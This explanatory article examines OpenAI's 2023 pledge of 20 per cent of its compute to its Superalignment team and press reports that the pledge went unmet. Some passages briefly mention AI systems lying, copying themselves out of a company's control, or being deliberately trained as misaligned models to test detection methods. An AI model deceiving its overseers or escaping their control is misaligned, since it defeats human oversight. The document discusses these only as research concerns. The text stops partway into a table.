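# Press reporting on OpenAI's unfulfilled 20 per cent compute pledge to its Superalignment team

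## The July 2023 pledge and the team it was made for

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced on 5 July 2023 that it was setting up a research group called the Superalignment team to work on how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It said it was dedicating 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far to this problem. The company dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had resigned. Days later, in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Jeremy Kahn (2024) cited about six unnamed sources who said the team had never received anything close to that share. People who doubt that AI companies keep their voluntary safety commitments now often cite the pledge.

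### Compute, alignment and superintelligence

People in the field call computing power "compute". Most of the compute behind AI comes from graphics processing units, or GPUs, chips first designed for drawing images that also suit the arithmetic of AI models. OpenAI uses them to train new models, run finished ones for customers and carry out research experiments. It divides one stock of GPUs among its teams in a budget that, according to Kahn, it reassesses every quarter. A GPU running a safety experiment can't train the next product at the same time, so a promise of compute required OpenAI to give up more than a general promise to take safety seriously would have. Outsiders could in principle have checked whether OpenAI kept the promise, but the company did not publish the size of the stock from which the 20 per cent would come.

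Alignment is research on making AI systems do what their makers and users intend. In 2023 the main technique was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), the Superalignment team's first paper, gave the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Human raters could not reliably judge whether the code did what the user wanted, or even whether it was safe to run.

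Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system much more capable than any human. OpenAI had the team focus on it rather than on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system roughly as capable as a person) because superintelligence is the harder case and the company was unsure how fast the technology would advance.

### The announcement

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, wrote the announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They expected superintelligence to be the most impactful technology ever invented and thought it could arrive within the decade, but warned that it "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". They wrote that nobody at the company had a way to steer a superintelligent system or prevent it from going rogue, and that existing techniques would not scale to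 it.

Sutskever and Leike would lead the team together, and they gave themselves four years to solve what they called the core technical challenges. A footnote defined success as producing evidence and arguments that convinced other machine-learning and safety researchers. Three weeks later, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike told the podcaster Daniel Filan (2023) that he had wanted a goal that was ambitious but still useful if AI progress turned out to be very fast. If the team missed it, he said, "we have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal".

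The team planned to have AI do most of the work. It would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that could do the job of a person who studies alignment, and then use large amounts of compute to run it on the harder problem of aligning systems smarter than itself. To align that first system, the team needed a way to train it on tasks too difficult for people to judge. Sutskever and Leike proposed using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, and studying how a model applies what it learns on tasks people can supervise to tasks they can't. The team would then check the result by automating the search for bad behaviour and for problems in the model's internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its checks caught them.

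Leike pictured machines taking over the research task by task, running experiments, reading the results and suggesting what to try next, until they were doing 99 per cent or more of the work. Working back from mid-2027, he wanted to know within two years which techniques could align the automated researcher, and to have it mostly built within three.

In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the blogger thezvi praised the compute commitment as far beyond what anyone had expected but was deeply sceptical of how OpenAI planned to use it. A system that can do alignment research at a human level, thezvi argued, is already a general intelligence and could equally well work on making AI more powerful. OpenAI would have to align that system before it could help, and flaws would then pass from each generation to the next, as in a game of telephone.

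Filan pressed Leike on much the same point, suggesting that a machine creative enough to solve alignment, and expert in how AI systems go wrong, might itself be dangerous. Leike answered that the individual tasks could be small and self-contained, so the system would not need long-run goals of its own. It could also be inefficient, since it only had to be useful to OpenAI and did not have to beat a competitor's product. He conceded that nobody knew in which order abilities would emerge as models grew. He hoped researchers could measure how good a model was at lying, or at copying itself out of the company's control, and compare that with how much it helped them. The disagreement was over whether models would reach a stage where they were good enough at the research but not yet good enough at deception to be dangerous, and in July 2023 neither side had much evidence about this.

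The plan needed a great deal of compute. Leike told Filan that "what we want to do is turn compute into alignment". As an example, he cited earlier OpenAI work in which GPT-4, the company's strongest model at the time, wrote a plain-language explanation for every neuron (a single small computing unit) in the much older GPT-2. The explanations weren't very good, but the researchers could score them automatically and so test whether more compute produced better ones. An automated alignment researcher would also turn compute into alignment work, on a far larger scale, because more GPUs would mean more copies of it at work. Leike presented the 20 per cent as an assurance that the compute would be available if the approach succeeded. He said there was still "a lot of work to do to figure out how to spend it wisely", and that the team might need much less than the pledge or much more.

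### The two wordings of the pledge

Sutskever and Leike stated the pledge twice in the announcement, in different terms. In the opening paragraph they wrote that OpenAI was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". In the body they wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" and gave the purpose as "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". They called the new team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" and said they expected many teams to contribute, from developing new methods to scaling them up to deployment.

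Someone who read only the opening would think the compute was for the Superalignment team and would probably be available fairly soon. The body mentions a four-year period and a problem that several teams might work on, and people later interpreted the figure in quite different ways. Leike's own recap was ambiguous. When Filan asked him about the announcement, he said the compute was going "to this effort", "or to the effort of aligning superintelligence".

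Both wordings include the phrase "secured to date", which Leike took to cover the compute OpenAI already had access to and everything it had ordered.

OpenAI also said that the team's work came "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models like ChatGPT, and on other risks such as misuse, disinformation, bias and economic disruption. This reflected an earlier reorganisation. Leike told Filan that his old alignment team had two halves. One, "practical alignment", worked on aligning GPT-4. After ChatGPT became a large product, that work moved to many other teams, and by the time of the interview it occupied probably more than a hundred people. The other half, "scalable alignment", dealt with problems that did not exist yet, and it became the Superalignment team. Some early coverage missed this distinction. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at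 Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI*, the team's work would "revolve around improving the safety of current models like ChatGPT", which OpenAI had put outside the team's remit.

### What OpenAI staff said at the launch

Leike promoted the pledge on Twitter the same day, in a thread that thezvi reproduced. "20% of compute is not a small amount", he wrote, adding that he was very impressed that OpenAI was willing to allocate resources at this scale. He called it "the largest investment in alignment ever made" and thought it probably exceeded everything humanity had spent on alignment research before. He was a little more careful with Filan, calling the second claim only plausible. He gave no figure in dollars or GPUs for either claim, so outsiders could not check the comparison.

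Filan asked Leike, the team's co-leader, why OpenAI had picked 20 per cent and not 5 or 80. Leike said the number had to be large enough to show that the company was serious. A much larger one, he said, could have raised doubts about whether OpenAI could realistically deliver it while still training the most advanced models, which also needs a lot of compute. He therefore regarded 20 per cent as a figure that OpenAI could deliver.

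Leike sometimes described the pledge more loosely. His thread began with "20% of its compute to date", which kept the announcement's limit, but further down he wrote only of "20% of compute", and to Filan he spoke of "20% of OpenAI's compute". Taken literally, the shorter versions are considerably more generous, because a fifth of OpenAI's compute would grow as the company bought more chips, while a fifth of what it had obtained or ordered by July 2023 is a fixed quantity.

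### The team and what it produced

The team was small for the share of compute promised to it. Leike said it had "20-ish" people in July 2023, expected perhaps 30 by the end of the year, and thought it unlikely to pass a hundred within the four years. Most of the previous alignment team had joined, along with researchers from elsewhere in OpenAI, and the company was advertising for machine-learning specialists who had never worked on alignment. Leike did not think headcount mattered much in the long run because he expected the automated researchers to amount to millions of virtual colleagues.

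The team's main published result came out on 14 December 2023, and OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) introduced it as the team's first paper. The researchers could not test how people would supervise a superintelligence, because none exists, so they studied a small model supervising a large one as a stand-in. In July, thezvi had suggested that the first step on such an agenda should be to get "a stupider less capable system to align a smarter more capable system".

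Burns and colleagues began by training a small model on a task with correct answers, then had it label new examples, mistakes included. They trained a much stronger model on those flawed labels. For comparison they also trained the strong model on the correct answers, which gave a ceiling for what it could do. Their measure, the "performance gap recovered", is the fraction of the distance between the small model and the ceiling that the strong model covers when it learns from the small one:

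performance gap recovered = (strong model taught by weak − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model)

In a hypothetical case where the small model scores 60 per cent, the ceiling is 90 and the strong model reaches 75 with the small model's labels, the strong model has recovered half of the gap, a score of 0.5. A score of 0 would mean that it did no better than the small model, and a score of 1 that it reached the ceiling despite the bad labels.

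The researchers tested this on 22 language-classification datasets, on chess puzzles, and on the data OpenAI used to teach ChatGPT which answers people prefer. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 taught it. When the researchers changed the training to encourage GPT-4 to make confident predictions, even where these contradicted its teacher, it recovered nearly 80 per cent and performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The results on the ChatGPT preference data were poor. This matters because that task is the closest to how OpenAI aligned its products, and Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale badly to superhuman models.

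"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" acknowledges that no method worked consistently in every setting. It also notes that future systems may imitate human errors more easily than today's large models imitate small models' errors. The large models had also learned from text by people who could already do the tasks, which may have made the right answers easier to draw out than they would be in a system that had gone beyond human ability.

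The experiments are a poor guide to how much compute the team had. The researchers used models from the GPT-4 family, but they saw it as an advantage that others could apply the method to any pair of models, without access to expensive ones. The paper did well among specialists. The *Weak-to-strong generalization* page on For Our Posterity, the site of co-author Leopold Aschenbrenner, lists an oral presentation at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

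Along with the paper, OpenAI released code and opened a grants programme for outside researchers. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* describes $10 million in funding, in partnership with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half of it for compute and research costs. OpenAI did not present this money as part of its 20 per cent compute pledge.

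Leike had hoped the team would have 30 people by the end of 2023. It had about 25 members when OpenAI disbanded it, Kahn reported, and the company reassigned them to other groups.

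## What 20 per cent of compute could have meant

When OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, outsiders could not work out how much compute the company had owed it, and some insiders apparently couldn't either. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI had never set clear metrics for calculating the 20 per cent or told the team which schedule it meant. It could have been 20 per cent each year for four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 to 2 per cent for the first three years and the bulk of the commitment in the fourth. This is one unnamed person's account, but it fits Leike's public remarks in July 2023, when he talked at length about the size of the commitment but never gave a timetable.

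The source's examples all concern the schedule. OpenAI also left room for argument about which compute the 20 per cent would come from and who would receive it.

### Which compute OpenAI was counting

Sutskever and Leike promised a share of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date", so on paper the base was fixed. Leike kept to this when interviewers pressed him. Filan asked whether he imagined keeping roughly the same proportion as new compute came in, and Leike said it depended on how things went. About two weeks after the announcement, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the careers charity 80,000 Hours' podcast, put a sceptical listener's question to him. The listener said that OpenAI's compute was growing every year, so a fifth of the July 2023 amount might end up small next to the total, and asked whether the company was perhaps increasing its spending on capabilities (making its AI more powerful)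 by much more than its spending on alignment.

Leike replied that the base, including the purchase orders, was "actually really a lot". He did not dispute that the share would shrink as the company grew, but argued that people should compare the pledge with other investments in alignment rather than with capabilities. By that standard, he said, it was an increase of much more than threefold, though he gave no figure for OpenAI's previous spending on alignment. He was also fairly confident that a team with a good plan could get more compute if it used up the 20 per cent.

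thezvi had noticed the same limit when the announcement came out, and thought OpenAI would probably have to go bigger later. Other writers were less careful. Engadget's *OpenAI is forming a team to rein in superintelligent AI* correctly gave the base as "currently secured compute power". The South China Morning Post wrote of 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to include future purchases. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, had the new team "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute", with no date at all. Even Wiblin, having just had the limit explained to him, introduced the episode by telling listeners that OpenAI would give "over 20% of their computational resources".

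The base is harder to pin down because accounts differ on whether it included purchase orders. Kahn described it as OpenAI's "then-available" computing resources, which would leave them out, while Leike explicitly included them. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that securing compute on this scale takes commitments made years in advance. If that was already true in 2023, some of the compute in the base was not running yet, and OpenAI could not have handed over a fifth of it on the first day. That would excuse a slow start, but it would also mean OpenAI owed more than a fifth of the machines it was then using.

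It is also unclear whether the pledge covered the compute Microsoft used to host OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a methods paper from a research organisation that tracks AI trends, puts the compute Microsoft uses this way at up to about a quarter of the size of OpenAI's own fleet. Epoch AI notes that a developer may have no operational control over such machines and so could not move them to research. OpenAI therefore seems unlikely to have meant to include them in 2023, but it has not said so.

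### Estimates of OpenAI's compute in 2023

Outsiders' estimates of OpenAI's compute come from either side of July 2023, and each of them measures something slightly different.

In April 2023 Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT reportedly cost over $600,000 daily to run* (2023) repeated an estimate by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that ChatGPT ran on 3,617 servers with 28,936 A100s, then a widely used Nvidia GPU, at a cost of about $694,000 a day. The estimate covers only the machines that answered users, and leaves out research, training and anything on order. In August *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2023), a blog post on the shortage of Nvidia's newer chip, spread widely in the industry, and VentureBeat's *Nvidia GPU shortage is top gossip of Silicon Valley* repeated its guess that OpenAI "might want" 50,000 H100s.

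The best figures came more than two years later, when Friar put OpenAI's compute at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, measured by the electrical power of the data centres. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) treats these as year-end numbers and converts them into chips, using the mix of GPUs that Nvidia was selling at the time. On that basis, OpenAI had the equivalent of roughly 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual work. OpenAI also seems to have rounded to the nearest 0.1 gigawatt, so the 2023 figure could be off by a quarter in either direction from rounding alone.

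Neither number is the total that the 20 per cent was to be taken from. OpenAI presumably held less compute in mid-2023 than at the end of the year, but its orders in July may have stretched well past December. Taking 100,000 H100s as a rough stand-in, the promised fifth would be 20,000, a very large amount for a team of about 25 people. That would have been 5 per cent of OpenAI's total by the end of 2024 and a little over 1 per cent by the end of 2025. The sceptical listener was right that the share would shrink, and OpenAI's growth shrank it much more than most people would have guessed in 2023.

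A fifth of whatever compute OpenAI had at the time would have been a far larger promise. In July 2024 the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted a report by the technology news site The Information that OpenAI was renting servers from Microsoft equivalent to 350,000 A100s, with about 290,000 of them running ChatGPT. If those had been all of OpenAI's machines, a fifth would have been 70,000, more than the 60,000 that ChatGPT left free. The 350,000 figure comes from an estimate of what it cost to run the models, so OpenAI probably had other machines for training. Still, by then a fifth of current compute would have competed directly with the company's main product for servers.

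### When the compute was due

The schedule is unclear partly because "compute" can mean a stock of chips or an amount of calculation. If OpenAI set aside a fifth of its chips for four years, researchers would get a fifth of the calculation all its chips can do each year. If it promised a fifth of one year's calculation, spread over four years, they would get a quarter as much. The announcement's longer wording, which includes "over the next four years", allows both readings.

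An example with made-up units shows how far the readings differ. Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and its total capacity then doubled every year. The table gives the alignment share in each year of the pledge. The second row assumes the back-loaded schedule adds up to the same 20 units as the even one, which Kahn's source did not specify.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
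|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent of the July 2023 base each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1 to 2 per cent of the base for three years, the rest in the fourth | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 14–17 | 20 |
| 20 per cent of the base each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 20 per cent of current compute, with capacity doubling yearly | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

The most generous reading would give the team fifteen times as much compute as the least generous. The least generous would give it 20 units in total, or 1.3 per cent of the 1,500 the company would have over the four years. Assuming that capacity doubles each year is cautious, because Friar's figures show it roughly tripling. If that continued through the fourth year, which is a guess, a fifth of each year's compute would come to 20, 60, 180 and 540 units, or 800 in all.

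Leike's plan gives the back-loaded schedule some support, because the heaviest use of compute, running many copies of the automated alignment researcher, would naturally come last. He told Wiblin that he didn't think anything the field had was "really ready to just be run at scale". He told Filan that GPT-4 was not smart enough to be much use on alignment research, and that the project might take longer if later models weren't good enough either. Someone at OpenAI could have cited all of this to defend giving the team little compute in its first year.

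His explanation of the number points the other way. He worried that a much larger share would clash with training the most advanced models, which only makes sense if he meant a fifth of the compute in use during that training. In the example, an even spread takes 5 per cent of the company's compute in the first year, 2.5 per cent in the second and well under 1 per cent by the fourth. OpenAI could have promised several times that much without endangering any training run. People generally understood the pledge as a large sacrifice, and Leike encouraged them to, but it would have been one only under the schedules that start in the first year.

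He may have thought of the 20 per cent more as a reserve than as a budget, since he had presented it to Filan as an assurance that the compute would be there if the approach worked. On this view OpenAI did not have to provide any compute in a given year, but it did have to approve the team's requests when the team had a good use for compute and had not reached the limit. Kahn's sources said that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned such requests down, and if they were right, the refusals matter most on this reading.

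### Who was to receive it

The Center for AI Safety newsletter and much of the later criticism assumed that the compute was for the Superalignment team. But when Wiblin suggested in July 2023 that the team might have about the most compute per person anywhere, Leike told him this was the wrong way to think about it, because it was "compute that's allocated to solve the problem, not necessarily for this particular team". For instance, his team might develop some methods, and another team that was good at scaling things up might then "spend a lot of it".

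This is strong evidence against treating the 20 per cent as the team's own budget. It came from one of the team's two leaders, well before anyone was arguing about whether OpenAI had kept its promise, and it is consistent with OpenAI's announcement, which said the company expected many teams to contribute. But it does little to explain a shortage inside the team. In Leike's scenario, the other team starts using compute once his researchers have found something worth scaling up, and his researchers would have needed compute to find it.

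Third, the compute could have been meant for all safety work, including work on the products OpenAI already sells. OpenAI later described the commitment in similar company-wide terms, although its announcement had treated the safety of current models separately. Leike made the same distinction to Wiblin, saying that fixing jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) and monitoring for abuse had to continue but happened "in the context of the ChatGPT product".

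In practice the boundary is less clear. Leike told Filan that if his team did its job well, its techniques should be useful for aligning GPT-5, and that this would be a way to check whether the research was any good. If a product team had then used one of those techniques to train GPT-5, OpenAI could fairly have counted some of that compute as work on superintelligence alignment, since the announcement referred to scaling methods "up to deployment". Leike also pointed out that RLHF had made models much more commercially valuable, which gave companies a reason to pay for that kind of research anyway. A broader definition of superintelligence alignment would have let OpenAI fill more of the 20 per cent with work it would have done without the pledge.

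### What OpenAI could already have broken by May 2024

The team existed for about ten and a half months of the planned 48, or 22 per cent of the period. In the example, the first year's capacity of 100 units would have produced 87.5 units of work in that time. The alignment share by mid-May 2024 would have been 17.5 units under either a fifth of the base each year or a fifth of current compute, because the two are identical in the first year. An even spread over the 48 months would have required about 4.4 units by then, and a back-loaded schedule between 0.9 and 1.8.

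The argument over the base therefore hardly matters for this period. OpenAI was in fact growing during those months, so the two versions would have differed a little. If its capacity grew steadily through 2024 at the pace Epoch AI estimates, the stand-in fifth of 20,000 H100s would still have been about 12 per cent of the company's compute in mid-May. If the team was getting 1 or 2 per cent, the share reporters later published, it would have been far short of the pledge on either base.

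The schedule matters much more. If OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the base every year, the first year ended on 5 July 2024. Between mid-May and that date, its whole stock could have produced only 12.5 more units. If alignment work had received less than 7.5 units by mid-May, about 9 per cent of the compute used until then, it could no longer have reached 20 for the year, even if OpenAI had switched off everything else. If the promise was to keep the share at 20 per cent throughout, OpenAI would have broken it in its first quarterly budget.

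Under an even spread, the team could have been well behind without OpenAI having strictly broken its pledge. If the team had received 1 to 2 per cent of the company's compute until mid-May, it would have needed between a quarter and a third of all the company's compute for the rest of the year to reach 5 units. That was unlikely but possible. Under the back-loaded schedule, 1 to 2 per cent was exactly what OpenAI owed at that stage. Most of the compute would fall due in the fourth year, from July 2026 to July 2027, so nobody could have shown a breach of that schedule in 2024, however little compute the team had.

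All this assumes that work on the problem could continue after the team was gone. If OpenAI owed the compute to the team itself, the total was fixed on the day the company disbanded it. To reach even the smallest total in the table, 20 units, the team would have had to use about 23 per cent of OpenAI's compute throughout its existence. Kahn's sources all said it never got anything close to 20 per cent of the secured amount. If they were right, OpenAI broke its pledge to the team whichever schedule it had in mind. On the reading Leike gave Wiblin, other groups could still have delivered the total, so judging whether OpenAI kept the pledge would require knowing how much compute they used.

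The phrase "never anything close to 20 per cent" doesn't by itself rule out the reading most convenient for OpenAI, that the compute was due on an even schedule. Under that schedule, a team getting a steady 5 per cent would have been exactly on time. The sources' statement is damaging because most people took the pledge to mean a fifth from the beginning, and Leike's reasons for choosing the number suggest that he did too.

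OpenAI would also have difficulty showing that it had kept the pledge. It would have to give the size of the July 2023 base, the amount of compute it had used on superintelligence alignment since then, and the rule for deciding which work counted. It would also need to choose a unit. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024 in two ways, and got the equivalent of 384,000 H100s from the power of the data centres and 506,000 from the company's cloud bills. Because these two reasonable methods differ by about a third, a company could report a noticeably higher or lower share without changing what any researcher received.

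## The first reports, in the week the team was dissolved

Ilya Sutskever announced on Tuesday 14 May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI, and Jan Leike followed within hours. The day before, the company had demonstrated GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation. Neither man mentioned compute in his announcement. Sutskever wrote a warm farewell, saying he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", and Leike wrote only "I resigned."

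Sutskever's departure surprised few people. In November 2023 he had joined other board members in firing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with whom he had clashed over how fast to develop AI. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to quit, and Altman was back within days. Sutskever said he regretted his part in the firing and largely disappeared from public view. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves High-Profile Safety Team After Chief Scientist Sutskever’s Exit* (2024) reports all this and cites an unnamed person who said that Sutskever's exit was the last straw for Leike after a series of disagreements with the company.

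Accounts of the week differ slightly on the dates. Both resignations were public by the morning of 15 May, when Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, reported them together. Leike's last day was Thursday 16 May, according to Editor & Publisher's *A former OpenAI leader says safety has taken a backseat* and Leike's own posts. Kahn says Leike announced his resignation on Friday 17 May, two days after Sutskever, but both details are wrong. Kahn probably mistook the day Leike explained his resignation for the day he resigned, and the error doesn't affect what Kahn's sources said about compute.

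Until that Friday, outsiders were guessing. *OpenAI: Exodus*, by thezvi, includes a reaction from a commenter called Linch, who wondered whether OpenAI would continue its compute commitments now that the two leaders had left. Linch evidently assumed that OpenAI had been keeping them. Arthur Breitman guessed that the company's priorities had shifted and that safety teams were not getting staff or GPUs, though he said he had low confidence in this.

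### Leike's posts of 17 May

Leike explained his decision on Friday morning in a thread on X. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. He thought the company should put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, alignment and the effects on society. Most outlets quoted his line that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

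Leike mentioned compute once in his thread. He wrote that over the past few months his team had been "sailing against the wind", and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and it was getting harder and harder to do the research. He did not mention the pledge or give a percentage, and he did not write that anybody had turned down a request.

Taken literally, the passage describes an occasional shortage in the months before May 2024. A team can be short of compute even if it receives everything its company promised, particularly when the whole industry is short of GPUs, as it was then. Still, Leike was an unusually good witness. He had led the team from the start and had praised the size of the commitment when OpenAI made it. He also spoke under his own name, which nobody else with direct knowledge of the team's compute seems to have done that week.

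Some writers made Leike's remark firmer than it was. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) said he criticised the company for not investing enough computing resources in working out how to control systems much smarter than people, which combines his sentence about compute with a separate post about why the research was urgent. thezvi summarised him as saying that OpenAI had dishonoured its public compute commitments, which he had not said. Bloomberg was more careful. It quoted Leike on compute and, several paragraphs later, noted that in July 2023 OpenAI had promised the team's work 20 per cent of its computing power at the time, but it did not say whether the company had delivered.

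### OpenAI's explanation

Wired first reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team, according to CNBC's *OpenAI dissolves team focused on long-term AI risks* (2024), which confirmed the news with one unnamed person. The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’* (2024) places Leike's thread after Wired's story. If that order is right, the news was already out when he posted, and he chose not to comment on it. He wrote only that he loved his team and that more exciting work was coming soon.

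OpenAI told Bloomberg the same day that it was no longer keeping the Superalignment team as a standalone group and was integrating it more deeply across its research to help the company achieve its safety goals. John Schulman, another co-founder, would be the scientific lead for alignment work. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team* (2024) reports that when the site asked whether the team was gone, OpenAI's press office first pointed to a post in which Altman thanked Leike and agreed that the company had "a lot more to do". A spokesperson later told Gizmodo that the work would be "more deeply ingrained across research", and that OpenAI would eventually move the team's members and projects to other teams.

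The company told both Gizmodo and Axios that this change had begun "weeks ago". If so, OpenAI had started to break up the team while both of its leaders still worked there, and their resignations were not the reason. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI had moved Pavel Izmailov, an author of the team's first paper, to other work before it let him go, and thezvi dates his firing to 11 April. This fits the company's version, though one transfer could have had many causes. Leike described himself as the superalignment lead up to 16 May, and by Kahn's account the company told the remaining members only after Leike had resigned that it was disbanding the team. Managers may have been planning the change for weeks without telling the people it affected.

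In the statements these outlets carried, OpenAI explained where the researchers would go but did not mention compute, although Leike had just raised it. The omission matters because the pledge could have outlasted the team. If the compute was for the problem rather than the team, as Leike had said in 2023, OpenAI could have moved it along with the projects, and could easily have told reporters if it had.

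Axios noted that Google and Meta had also dispersed their safety teams, arguing, as OpenAI did, that the work should happen throughout the company. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to make sure safety work gets resources. Their point was relevant at OpenAI because the company budgeted its GPUs by team. Alignment researchers spread across other groups would presumably have had to compete for compute within those groups' budgets, which would have made their share even harder for outsiders to measure.

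### The first report of refused requests

By that weekend, Kyle Wiggers of TechCrunch had published the first press account of OpenAI denying the team's requests for compute. Wiggers, as quoted by thezvi, wrote that the team had been promised 20 per cent of the company's compute, "according to a person from that team", but that "requests for a fraction of that compute were often denied", which kept the team from doing its work.

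Leike's posts had complained in general terms about a shortage of compute. Wiggers connected the shortage to the pledge and reported that OpenAI had turned down a series of requests from the team for GPUs. The requests were for less than the promised share, so OpenAI could not explain the refusals by saying that the team had asked for too much. The refusals are also hard to reconcile with the idea that the 20 per cent was a reserve.

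The source was still one unnamed person. A member of the team would have known whether managers were refusing its requests, and is a better source on this than someone "familiar with the situation", but might not have known how much compute OpenAI had or what other groups were using for alignment work. "Often" implies that OpenAI approved some requests, and the quoted sentences don't give the size of the requests or the amount of compute the team already had. Refusing another 5 per cent to a team that had 10 per cent would be different from refusing it to a team that had 1 per cent. Wiggers also described the pledge as 20 per cent of the company's compute, without saying that it covered only the compute secured by July 2023.

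thezvi wrote that TechCrunch "confirms" that OpenAI had failed to honour its commitments. That was too strong for one anonymous account, even with Leike's remark behind it. Leike had confirmed that there was a shortage, and the claim that OpenAI was refusing compute it had promised still rested on a single person.

### Exit agreements and who could speak

On the same Friday, Vox explained why so few former employees were talking. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported that she had seen the non-disparagement agreement OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. It forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

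Piper set out how this worked in posts that thezvi reproduced. OpenAI paid its staff partly in "profit participation units", which for many were worth more than their salary. The paperwork they signed on joining said they had to sign a "general release" within sixty days of leaving, or the company would cancel their units. A general release is normally a promise not to sue, but OpenAI's also contained the ban on criticism and a clause requiring them to keep the document itself secret. Employees could sell their units only at sales that OpenAI organised, and it could exclude former staff at its discretion, even if they had signed.

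Under these terms, a former member of the Superalignment team who said publicly that OpenAI had withheld the promised compute could have lost a great deal of money. William Saunders, who had resigned from the team in February, replied "no comment" when asked why he had left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April, refused to sign and gave up equity worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, so he could tell Vox under his own name that he had lost trust in OpenAI's leadership. But he was still under a confidentiality agreement, and such agreements presumably cover the size of a team's compute budget. Ending the ban on criticism would have let former staff complain more openly, but not necessarily publish figures.

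Leike's position is unclear. His last day was 16 May, so if the same terms applied to him, he had until mid-July to decide whether to sign. A post on an effective altruism forum, *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, called it plausible, given the tone of his thread, that he too had turned the agreement down. He may have kept his remarks about compute mild for legal reasons, or because he thought they were fair.

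OpenAI replied to Piper after her article came out. A spokesperson said the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources took this as a change of policy, and when she asked whether it was, the spokesperson answered that the "statement reflects reality". On Saturday afternoon Altman wrote on X that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, that it should never have been there, and that he had not known about it and was embarrassed. He said OpenAI had never used the provision and had been rewriting the paperwork for about a month, and he invited worried former employees to contact him.

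Altman had confirmed the main point of the Vox report about a day after it appeared. But he did not release the people who had already signed, and when Piper asked whether OpenAI would hold them to the agreements, the company referred her to its statement. During the week of the resignations, former staff had only Altman's offer to rely on. OpenAI later promised to release former employees, according to a commenter in *OpenAI Fallout*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. The commenter cited Bloomberg and doubted that the promise had reached everyone.

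thezvi concluded that the lack of accusations from former employees was no longer strong evidence that nothing was wrong. This is right, and it applies to the pledge. The fact that nobody from the team had complained publicly about compute before May 2024 tells us little about whether the team was getting it. The agreements also give an ordinary reason for TechCrunch's source to have stayed anonymous. They don't make that person's account any more accurate, and readers had no means of checking it.

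### The evidence by 20 May

By Monday 20 May it was clear that the team was gone and that Leike, its former co-leader, thought it had sometimes been short of compute. thezvi went further, writing that "we also know" OpenAI had not honoured the commitment. The published evidence didn't yet show this, because nobody had compared what the team received with what OpenAI had promised. Everything Leike and TechCrunch's source had said was also consistent with the team getting its 5 per cent a year on the even schedule and failing to get more.

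Reporters had not established who turned the requests down, or whether the trouble began after the fight over Altman in November or had been there from the start. Leike's phrase "past few months" suggests the later date but doesn't rule out the earlier one. On the morning of 21 May Kahn published the accounts of about six people who did compare the team's compute with the promised 20 per cent. All of them were anonymous because they feared for their jobs, their vested equity or both.

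## Fortune's report of 21 May 2024

Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, published his article four days after OpenAI confirmed that the Superalignment team no longer existed. About half a dozen people "familiar with the functioning" of the team told him that OpenAI had never given it the promised 20 per cent of compute. Leike had already complained of a shortage, and TechCrunch's source had described refused requests, but Kahn's sources also compared what the team got with the pledge, named the executive who passed on the refusals, and explained how the company allocated its GPUs.

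The number of people behind each claim varies a lot, and for some claims Kahn gave no number.

| What Kahn reported | Who told him |
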